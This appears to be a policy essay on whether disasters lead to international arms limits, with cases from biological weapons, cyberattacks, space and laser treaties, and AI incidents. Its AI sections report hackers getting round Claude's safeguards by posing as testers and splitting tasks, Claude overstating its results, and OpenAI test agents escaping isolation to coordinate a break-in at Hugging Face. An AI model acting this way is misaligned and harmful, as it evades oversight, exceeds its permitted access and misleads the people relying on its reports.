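At home, the United States acted quickly. In October 2001 the Patriot Act added criminal penalties to existing laws on biological weapons, as Brickley described in *New Antiterrorism Tenets Trouble Scientists*. An act of June 2002 required anyone who held, used or transferred certain dangerous agents to register, according to the Department of Energy's *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002* (2002).

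Spending rose even more sharply. CSBA's *Avoiding the Plague* puts federal spending on defence against biological attack at about $8 billion in the 2007 fiscal year, more than four times the level before September 2001, adjusted for inflation. Only a few per cent of this went to preventing other countries and groups from acquiring such weapons. One drawback is that more research on dangerous agents usually gives more people access to them. If the investigators were right about Ivins, the danger in 2001 came from someone with that kind of access.

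International rules came in April 2004, when the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* (2004). It requires every country to outlaw the making, possession and transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by "non-State actors", such as terrorists and companies acting without lawful authority. Countries must also secure related materials and control their export. The resolution bound all UN members at once, without ratification. Some objected that the council's 15 members were making law for everyone, but others thought the threat too urgent for years of treaty talks.

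The resolution set up a committee to read countries' reports on what they had done, but it sent no inspectors and did not change the Biological Weapons Convention. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, attribute the resolution to general concern about terrorism and the spread of weapons. A more immediate prompt was probably the exposure, a few months earlier, of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that sold nuclear technology. The anthrax letters were at most one cause among several.

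### Two cyberattacks and a UN group that failed

WannaCry, which locked people out of their files and demanded a ransom, began spreading on 12 May 2017. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to Wilkinson and colleagues in their Chatham House paper. More than a third of the trusts that run the National Health Service in England had files locked, and hospitals cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances. The attack cost the health service £92 million, and estimates of the worldwide cost are around $8 billion.

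NotPetya followed on 27 June. It hit banks, ministries and companies in Ukraine, then spread to multinationals such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Nobody is known to have died because of either attack.

Between the two attacks, a UN expert group on the security of computer networks, which had members from 25 countries and worked by consensus, broke up without agreement. An earlier group had agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The 2017 group was supposed to say more about how international law applies. The United States wanted its report to confirm that the right of self-defence and the laws of war cover cyberspace. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and justify unilateral punishment by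 powerful states. Russia and China reportedly had similar objections.

The talks ended on 23 June, six weeks after WannaCry and four days before NotPetya, so only WannaCry could have influenced them. WannaCry evidently did not persuade anyone to give way. The dispute predated the attack, and no government had yet formally accused another of carrying it out. The United States, Britain and several allies publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility.

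Even a successful report would not have been binding. Microsoft had proposed a binding treaty called a "Digital Geneva Convention" in February 2017, and it repeated the call after WannaCry. The company also criticised governments for collecting software flaws instead of reporting them, because WannaCry had exploited one that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. In November the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to reveal, but American agencies could still keep some secret.

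### Whether WannaCry clarified the rules

Wilkinson and colleagues are more positive about the aftermath. They say WannaCry strengthened national cyber authorities and helped clarify what states may not do in cyberspace, such as attacking hospitals. Britain centralised its response to cyber crises and began to treat cyber risks as a matter for its central emergency unit. Its National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened only months before, gained authority from its part in the response.

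The claim about national authorities is convincing, at least for Britain, but the claim about norms is weaker. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves trace the UN norms to 2015, two years before WannaCry, and say that later talks reaffirmed them and put them into practice. When UN groups highlighted the protection of health care in 2021, they cited the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials may have learned from WannaCry why the norm on critical infrastructure mattered, but the norm already existed, and NotPetya appears to have violated it within weeks of WannaCry.

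They also concede that WannaCry produced "minimal international governance" because, they say, no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms. That is only partly right. The UN had no body that could respond to an attack, but it did have a group discussing the rules for one. The group already had an agreed set of norms to build on, but its members were divided.

The UN talks resumed after the General Assembly created two competing groups in 2018, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States. Both groups reaffirmed the 2015 norms in 2021. A permanent forum called the global mechanism has since replaced them. It covers threats, norms, international law and help for poorer countries, but it cannot bind anyone, investigate an attack or decide who was responsible.

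In December 2024 the UN adopted the Convention against Cybercrime, which requires its parties to outlaw offences such as online fraud and breaking into computers, and to help each other collect electronic evidence. It takes effect after 40 ratifications. It does not limit what a government's own military or intelligence services may do to another country's networks. The 2017 attacks also do not explain the treaty well, because Russia, the country accused of NotPetya, led the push for it, and the United States and the European Union voted in 2019 against starting the talks.

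### Too small a shock, or too much freedom to lose

A defender of the disaster theory could argue that these shocks were too small. The Congressional Research Service called the anthrax attacks "small in scale" compared with the scenarios experts had imagined, and the attacks killed five people, far fewer than Hiroshima or COVID-19 did. An attack that killed tens of thousands might have changed the American position.

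The anthrax letters were a strong enough shock to move the American government, which changed the law twice in nine months and multiplied federal spending. The 2017 cyberattacks cost other countries far more than West European governments said they had lost from Chernobyl, though Chernobyl frightened people in a way that locked computers did not. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that narrow, technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad ones, because experts can handle them without top-level political bargaining.

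After the anthrax letters killed five people, the United States expanded the biodefence programmes it had wanted to keep inspectors away from. An attack that killed 5,000 could have led it to expand them further, and might not have made it more willing to let inspectors in.

The explanation that leading states valued their freedom of action fits better, and the rules that governments did accept support it.

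| Rules | Legally binding? | Whom they mainly restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection protocol, rejected in 2001 | would have been | states |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | yes | private groups and individuals |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | no | states |
| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | yes, once in force | private groups and individuals |

Governments accepted binding rules aimed mostly at other people and voluntary rules for themselves. The American response to the cyberattacks fit this pattern. In 2018 President Trump made it easier for the military to get approval for offensive cyber operations, and US Cyber Command adopted a policy of disrupting attackers on foreign networks before they could strike. Russia has long asked for a binding treaty on information security, but Western governments suspect it mainly wants international backing for controlling what people say online.

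"Freedom of action" means something different in the two cases. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and wanted to protect its defensive research and its companies' methods from disclosure under the protocol. In cyberspace, several governments wanted to keep weapons they were already using.

Mahley's argument about verification also deserves weight. If inspections would really have found nothing, then rejecting them cost the United States little security, and even a modest risk to its secrets was reason enough. Cuba complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the protocol and then rejected it for being weak. That is a fair criticism, but it does not show that a stricter protocol would have worked. Cyberweapons are even harder to verify, since they consist of code that a government can copy and hide. (Cyberattacks that involve AI come up in later sections.)

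Domestic defence was also easier than international agreement. Congress could fund vaccines and regulate laboratories without Iran's consent, and Britain could reorganise its response to cyberattacks without Russia's. Once a government has done these things, it can tell voters that it has acted, and it has less need of a treaty that might not work. Preparing for a crisis by strengthening national institutions therefore helps a country cope with a shock, but it can also reduce the pressure to reach agreements with rivals.

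## Weapons bans agreed before any disaster

Every case so far began with a disaster or a near miss, so none can show whether states accept limits without one. Two treaties offer a better test. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit, where no country had put any. A 1995 protocol to the CCW, the convention under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, bans lasers designed to blind people, which no army had used widely. Both treaties are binding, and the United States, Russia and China have joined them.

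### Lasers designed to blind

Armies had long used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. By the 1980s several were also studying lasers that would destroy part of an enemy soldier's retina, an injury doctors cannot repair. Sweden had proposed a ban as early as 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that when Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. She worked for the ban as a lawyer at the ICRC, so she may overrate her own side's influence.

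The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on how lasers damage eyes, how people cope with sudden blindness and whether the law already forbade blinding laser weapons. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure that showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War and expressed the hope that a ban would not have to wait for many new victims.

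In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly because of public anger about landmines, and this created the chance to negotiate on lasers. Many governments worried that new protocols would be a distraction, but Sweden pressed them until they left room for some. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers. Only the American delegation opposed having one at all, but the conference was likely to require consensus.

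That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair. According to its sales leaflet, one of the main uses was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people permanently up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck says these products ended the indifference of many ministries, which had assumed the weapons were decades away if they ever came. Here a product launch had the effect that people expect from a warning shot.

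In May, Human Rights Watch published details of the American laser programmes. The Pentagon began a high-level review, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, on 31 July in favour of a ban. On 1 September, Perry prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations. The Pentagon later said it hoped to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. This motive is plausible because a weapon that fits on a rifle would probably have reached many armies, and American soldiers would have been among its targets.

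Delegates in Vienna needed only four half-day sessions to settle the text, which the conference adopted on 13 October 1995. They saved time by leaving out some proposals. Ten states wanted to ban production as well as use and transfer, but four objected that this would require verification. The text also omitted an Austrian clause on resolving disputes about compliance. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers could face war crimes charges if an ordinary range-finder blinded someone, so the protocol requires "feasible precautions" and exempts accidental blinding. The exemption extends to lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that it cannot cover a laser aimed at binoculars, because the laser would blind the person holding them without damaging the binoculars.

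The United States went further than the text required, cancelling the rifle laser while the Vienna talks were still under way. Norinco also seems to have withdrawn its product.

When the protocol took effect in July 1998, an ICRC press release, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield. This slightly oversimplifies the history, because British warships had carried a laser to dazzle pilots in the early 1980s, and Human Rights Watch reported that the United States sent two laser systems to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in that war who lost the sight in his eye after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. The ICRC considered him one of the first known victims. But one reported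 injury is hardly a disaster, and Doswald-Beck's long account of the American reversal does not mention him.

The landmine talks are a useful comparison because they took place at the same conference under the same rules. Mines had killed and injured large numbers of civilians, and public concern about them was far greater. Yet of the two main tasks in Vienna, governments completed only the laser protocol, as SIPRI notes. They did not agree on amended rules for mines until May 1996. Armies already owned mines and had plans for using them, which apparently mattered more than the number of victims.

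### Nuclear weapons in orbit

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, some American generals wanted to study satellites that could drop nuclear bombs. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025) describes how civilian officials resisted. A bomb in orbit would have been less accurate and more vulnerable than a missile on the ground, and slower to reach its target.

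In spring 1962 Canada proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space, separate from the broader disarmament plans that both superpowers officially favoured. Kennedy's advisers recommended opposing it because it provided for no inspections. Kennedy asked whether a simple declaration might still serve American interests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would set a bad precedent and let the Soviet Union develop an orbital weapon in secret, but on 2 October Kennedy decided to seek a declaration anyway. The Soviet government replied that the United States would first have to give up its foreign bases.

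A year later the Soviet Union had dropped that condition. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, submitted by Mexico, calling on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, when both countries were preparing to land people on the Moon and officials worried about rival territorial claims there.

The American and Soviet drafts already agreed on most points. The two countries argued longest over access to bases on the Moon and to satellite-tracking stations on Earth. The United States wanted the right to enter any lunar base at any time, and the Soviet Union wanted access to any tracking station that a country had opened to others. According to Buono, the Americans eventually accepted that visits would be reciprocal and require advance notice, and the Soviets let each country decide whom to admit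 to its tracking stations. Moscow had also wanted to keep private companies out of space. Under an earlier compromise, according to Inside Science, companies could operate there if governments made sure that they followed international agreements.

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none, and it took effect that October. It now has 118 parties, according to Barentine and Venkatesan (2026). They write that the superpowers and their allies framed it when only the two superpowers could launch anything into space, though France had put a small satellite into orbit in 1965. Even with that exception, few governments had to give up a capability of their own.

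Washington also wanted the rule because a ban on bombs in orbit helped it present other military satellites as peaceful. Kennedy's government wanted to protect the military uses of space it valued while preventing those it wanted neither side to have, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. It valued spying most. The Soviet Union had denounced spy satellites as a violation of its sovereignty, but by the summer of 1963 it had useful ones of its own and stopped objecting.

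The treaty gives no one the right to inspect satellites, although the lack of inspections had prevented a ban on underground nuclear tests. Verification matters less when a country would gain little by cheating, and a Pentagon official, Cyrus Vance, told senators that the Soviet Union could secretly orbit a few bombs but that so few would not pose a significant threat.

### Antarctica and germ weapons

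Two other treaties fit the same pattern, with complications. In the Antarctic Treaty of December 1959, twelve countries agreed to keep military activity and nuclear explosions off the continent and to set aside their disputes over territory. There had been minor clashes, including one in 1952 when Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party, but no disaster. The treaty lets its members inspect one another's stations at any time. The Soviet Union resisted inspections almost everywhere else, but it could accept them in Antarctica because it had nothing to hide there.

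The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less convincing example, because Japan had already attacked Chinese towns with plague and other diseases during the Second World War, though this does not seem to have driven the negotiations. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, on which governments could not agree. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought they were slow and unpredictable, added little to a nuclear arsenal, and might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, which increased public hostility to such programmes and may have helped the ban a little, though the suspected cause was nerve gas rather than germs.

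The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971. Washington thought a ban would mean giving up little, but the secret Soviet weapons programme suggests that the Soviet military disagreed.

### Did states give up anything they wanted?

Critics can reply that governments banned things they had little use for. The Chicago Tribune mocked the Outer Space Treaty on these grounds, remarking that no "wars of liberation" were brewing on Jupiter. Buono quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who judged the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space.

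| Treaty | What members gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | military bases and nuclear tests on the continent | research stations |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | nuclear weapons in orbit, military bases on the Moon | long-range missiles, spy satellites, anti-satellite weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | germ weapons | nuclear and chemical weapons, defensive research |
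| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | using or transferring lasers designed to blind | range-finders, targeting lasers, the right to produce |

Buono replies that the space treaty faced real opposition and that orbital bombs had serious supporters. The US Air Force had studied them for years. Even Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, thought they might strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack riskier.

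But the Soviet record supports the critics. While its diplomats negotiated, the Soviet Union was developing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circle, so it could approach the United States from the south and avoid the main warning radars. Its first fully successful test came two days before the treaty signing. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, then suggested that the weapon did not violate the treaty because it did not complete an orbit. The treaty therefore left the Soviet weapon alone and banned a full-orbit version that neither government was building. The Soviet Union stopped testing its weapon in 1971, but a later Russian military report attributed the slowdown to the lack of effective American missile defences, which had left the weapon with less to evade.

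The laser protocol is harder to dismiss because the United States gave up a weapon that was ready for production. But it insisted at the time that lasers in general were "absolutely vital" to its forces, and it took care to protect their other uses.

*Arms Control in Outer Space* (Ford, 2020), written while Ford was a US assistant secretary of state, discusses why later attempts to limit weapons in space failed. Countries had come to depend on satellites by then, which made it more useful to be able to destroy an enemy's. China shot down one of its own satellites in a test in 2007.

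The critics are right about the limits of these cases. Governments agree to a ban when they think it is better than having none. A disaster can persuade them of that, but so can a sales leaflet, and they need no disaster to accept a ban that requires them to give up little. These cases offer little hope for a limit on how capable AI systems may become, because the leading countries expect great military and economic benefits from them. They offer more hope for narrow red lines. For example, in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not binding, but the 1963 resolution on weapons in space was not binding either.

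Autonomous weapons are probably more like landmines in 1995 than like blinding lasers. Armies are already buying them and expect to rely on them, so they would give up more under a ban now than they would have ten years ago.

### Earlier shocks in the background

Defenders of the disaster theory can also argue that these treaties followed shocks, even if nobody had used the banned weapons. The space treaty is their strongest example.

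Governments were discussing rules for space before Sputnik, though the launch made them seem more urgent. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* reports that Western governments proposed reserving space for peaceful purposes in 1957, and that the Soviet Union refused because it was preparing to launch Sputnik. Sputnik also encouraged the arms race. It prompted the American physicist Nicholas Christofilos to propose exploding nuclear weapons in space to create a radiation belt that would disable incoming missiles. The United States tried the idea three times in 1958.

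On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test, Starfish Prime, put out hundreds of street lamps in Hawaii and damaged at least six satellites, including Britain's first. It drew protests around the world, and Kennedy worried about the safety of astronauts. Buono makes a good case that the test strengthened support for the 1963 test ban, which covers explosions in space. Its link to the ban on bombs in orbit is weaker, since Canada had proposed that ban in the spring and Kennedy had set up a committee on space agreements in May. The US Air Force used what it learned from the tests to build an anti-satellite weapon.

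Buono also counts the ban on orbital bombs among the results of the Cuban missile crisis. His own dates weaken this claim for the American side, because Kennedy made his decision two weeks before he learned of the missiles. The claim is more plausible for the Soviet side, which refused the offer during the crisis and accepted it within a year. But by then the Soviets had also changed their minds about spy satellites, and Buono does not show whether that or the crisis mattered more. The crisis may have hastened the 1963 resolution, but it hardly explains why governments turned that resolution into a treaty more than three years later, when they were mostly thinking about the Moon.

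The obvious candidate for a disaster that led to the ban on blinding lasers is the suffering caused by landmines. Governments met in Vienna because of that suffering, which is partly why the campaigners against lasers had a forum. But it did not give the United States a reason to change its position on lasers.

In a broader version of the argument, people can foresee a new harm only because they remember a similar one. The ICRC put gas victims on its brochure about lasers. In the late 1950s, space lawyers cited the failure to control the atomic bomb as a reason to act before space technology got ahead of the law. Both drew on earlier disasters. But if gas attacks in 1918 count as the disaster behind a 1995 treaty, almost any treaty will have one. AI would have one too, since its critics can point to Hiroshima, Chernobyl or COVID-19, so a missing disaster could not explain the lack of an AI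 treaty.

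## AI incidents before July 2026

By the summer of 2026, critics of AI could cite some alarming incidents involving AI instead of relying on disasters from other fields. None led to a binding international limit. The closest results were an EU ban on one kind of AI system, after a scandal over sexual images, and an American order that cut foreigners off from two AI models for 18 days. The deadliest incident, a missile strike on an Iranian school, led mostly to inquiries.

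### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. The Option Space treats the release as an early warning shot, although it did no obvious harm, because it made politicians and the public notice what AI could do. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI's dangers. European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

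In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, but companies gave them access voluntarily.

The release of ChatGPT put AI on the agenda of most powerful governments, which is much of what people expect a disaster to do. But nobody had a treaty text ready, and no government had suffered a harm that it wanted others to stop. The release also showed how popular and profitable AI might be, which gave governments a reason to promote it.

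### The school in Minab

Reports of AI use in war had accumulated for several years. According to Prospect, the Israeli military used a program called Lavender in 2023 to mark nearly 37,000 Palestinians as militants, with very little human review. The account came from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the military disputed it. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, has confirmed that the United States used AI targeting in a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student.

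A far deadlier case came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, when Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports at least 165 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175, many of them young children. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), American investigators preliminarily concluded in March that their own military was responsible.

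The mistake seems to have started with old records. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

Accounts differ on AI's role in the deadly school strike in Iran. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in the campaign. Maven, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources. Anthropic's AI model Claude ran inside it and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But a source close to Anthropic, cited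 in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, denied that Claude had drawn up target lists. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people for the strike.

Officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to Bloomberg said some staff had relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The inquiry was still secret when these accounts appeared. The accounts are good evidence that the military used AI on a large scale and had the wrong record for the school, but nobody has shown that an AI system chose the school as a target.

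The official response was mostly domestic. More than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to question how far the military had used AI in the strikes. A Senate committee voted to limit his travel funds until he released the inquiry, according to Amnesty International USA. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* reports that the military command responsible for the region tightened its targeting procedures and began using more AI to check intelligence. Internationally, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its report is not binding.

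The rules under discussion in Geneva probably would not have covered the Minab strike, which killed children and gave campaigners against autonomous weapons a terrible example. Those rules concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and the American military says that people made the final decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same reason for saying that the strike had not crossed his company's red lines, whether or not it involved Claude. A broader treaty on AI in targeting would have had little effect without American consent, and the United States was at war with Iran, where the strike took place.

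### An espionage campaign and a wave of sexual images

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September and disclosed in November. Hackers used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms testing defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

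Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

Anthropic is the only source for this account, including the claim that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Its report names no victims and contains no technical evidence that outsiders could use to check who was responsible. The company also had some commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful and that its staff could catch abuse. The response was voluntary and came mostly from Anthropic, which says it banned the accounts, improved its detection and notified the authorities. Even if every claim is true, the campaign was unlikely to lead to a treaty,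 because the governments that would have to agree to one also spy.

The sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, harmed far more people. From late December 2025, users made millions of intimate images of real people without their consent, according to The Record. The European Commission opened a formal investigation in January. By March, EU governments and members of the European Parliament were each adding a ban to a bill already under discussion.

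The Commission had proposed that bill in November 2025, before the scandal, to simplify the EU's rules on AI. The Parliament approved the final version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. EU governments completed its adoption on 29 June 2026, six months after the images began to spread.

From 2 December 2026, the law prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the ban covers a provider only if such images are the system's purpose or a foreseeable and reproducible result. A company can still offer a general image generator if it has adequate safeguards. The same law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and,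 for some products, August 2028.

This is the clearest case of an AI incident leading to something like a red line. The ban is binding in 27 countries, and legislators seem to have added it because of the scandal. But they already had a bill to attach it to and could pass it without unanimous consent, whereas a single government can block a text in Geneva. The ban also took no military advantage away from governments and probably cost most AI companies little.

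### Mythos and the June export order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about it that month. Banks and other companies hurried to repair serious weaknesses that Mythos had exposed. The alarm was about what attackers might do with such a model, not about damage they had already done with it.

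The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. President Trump had scrapped an earlier version two weeks before, after industry objected, according to CIO Dive. CSIS, a Washington research institute, judged in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's general approach.

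Ten days later, the same administration acted much more forcefully against two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. An export control order barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. To comply, Anthropic cut off every customer that evening.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials appeared worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the method find only a few minor, already known flaws, which rival models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government's letter gave no details, so it is hard to judge how serious the danger was.

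The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let officials test its most advanced models before release. The June order was binding, but it resembled the American policy of atomic secrecy after 1945 more than arms control, because it restricted who could use the models and left Anthropic free to build more powerful ones.

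Mythos may have had a larger effect on diplomacy. The United States and China had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and had not formally discussed its risks since, according to AI Safety in China. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, the two countries discussed a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Officials said shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions before the summit, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

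This is the best evidence from before July 2026 that an AI event changed a powerful government's position on international talks. However, the officials' account is second-hand, and Bessent instead attributed Beijing's interest to the United States being ahead. Best practices would also not be binding, and not everyone who favoured the talks wanted them to lead to limits. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical best practices instead of an arms-control-style deal.

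### Why the incidents did not become one shock

| Event | Domestic or regional response | International response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | safety institutes (voluntary testing), additions to the EU's AI Act (binding) | Bletchley declaration (voluntary) |
| Minab strike, 2026 | congressional pressure, new targeting procedures | UN-backed report (non-binding) |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | account bans and notices to authorities | no agreement |
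| Sexual images, 2025–26 | EU prohibition (binding) | no agreement |
| Mythos and its successors, 2026 | early testing (voluntary), export order (binding, then lifted) | plan for US–China best practices (voluntary) |

The binding measures were all domestic or regional, partly because national law could deal with much of the harm. The United States had already made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, through the Take It Down Act of May 2025. Hacking is illegal in most countries whether or not the hacker uses AI, and the June executive order only told prosecutors to prioritize such cases. A government that can act alone has less reason to bargain with its rivals, as the American response to the anthrax letters also suggests.

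The victims of the sexual images lived in many countries, and most had no connection to one another. A woman whose picture someone had altered with Grok had a grievance against a user, a company and perhaps a regulator, whereas after Chernobyl governments had a grievance against the Soviet Union.

Information also came out slowly, whereas everyone learns of Birkland's focusing events almost at once. The world learned of the deaths in Minab within hours, but details about AI's role leaked out over months. By then the strike was already part of an argument about the war. AI's cyber abilities also grew gradually, with each new model only somewhat better than others already on sale.

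Disputes over responsibility made it harder to agree on a remedy. The Option Space points out that after an AI failure, people can blame the model, how someone deployed it or an attacker who misused it. In Minab they could also blame an unlinked database and a hurried air campaign. People who blame the database will want better records, while those who blame Maven may want to keep AI out of targeting. The US military chose to adopt better checks and more AI.

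These explanations fit some cases better than others. Minab's victims were not scattered, and the evidence that American missiles killed them was strong within two weeks. The more likely obstacle there was that the country responsible did not want to restrict itself. Washington reacted more strongly to Mythos, which threatened American banks, than to the Minab strike, which killed more than 100 Iranian children. The number of deaths seems to have mattered less than who was at risk, as with the European leaders Alexandrova studied.

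### Whether small incidents add up

The Option Space suggests that international rules could grow out of narrow responses to repeated incidents, each of which leaves behind some expertise, a procedure or a working relationship. It may therefore be wrong to look for one large shock. The paper's best example comes from nuclear power. After Chernobyl, operators around the world set up an association to review one another's plants, modelled on the body the American industry had created after Three Mile Island.

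AI offers some support for this. The United States created its AI safety institute in response to the concern that followed ChatGPT. The institute, since renamed, was still testing models for companies when Mythos appeared. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expected agencies to build on its work under the June order. The Geneva meeting of 2024 achieved little, but it gave Washington and Beijing a precedent when they wanted to talk again.

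But governments also undid some of this work. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 resembles a mandatory requirement from the Biden years that Trump had revoked in January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, a successor to Bletchley. The EU banned one use of AI in the same law that delayed many other duties. The rules did not get steadily stricter, as we would expect if concern had simply been accumulating.

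People can also get used to repeated incidents. In November 2025, a single hacking group that used Claude made news worldwide. Anthropic's September 2026 survey of misuse includes 37 numbered groups, according to an index of the company's reports. The two reports are not directly comparable, because the first describes a single campaign and the second covers many kinds of abuse. But few politicians will react to the 37th group as they did to the first, even if it does more damage.

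## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the diplomacy that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task with little supervision, and nobody had told these agents to break in. The attack is the nearest thing to a focusing event that AI has had, because it was sudden and unusual, it happened to one identifiable company, and most politicians presumably learned of it at the same time as the public.

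By the end of September, several AI companies had paused some of their work and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The United States and China had also announced an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. None of these measures limits what a state or a company may build. The attack's influence on them is also uncertain, because Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold talks on AI two months before it.

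### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack was mainly the work of an internal research model that the company did not intend to release, running with fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without access to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.)

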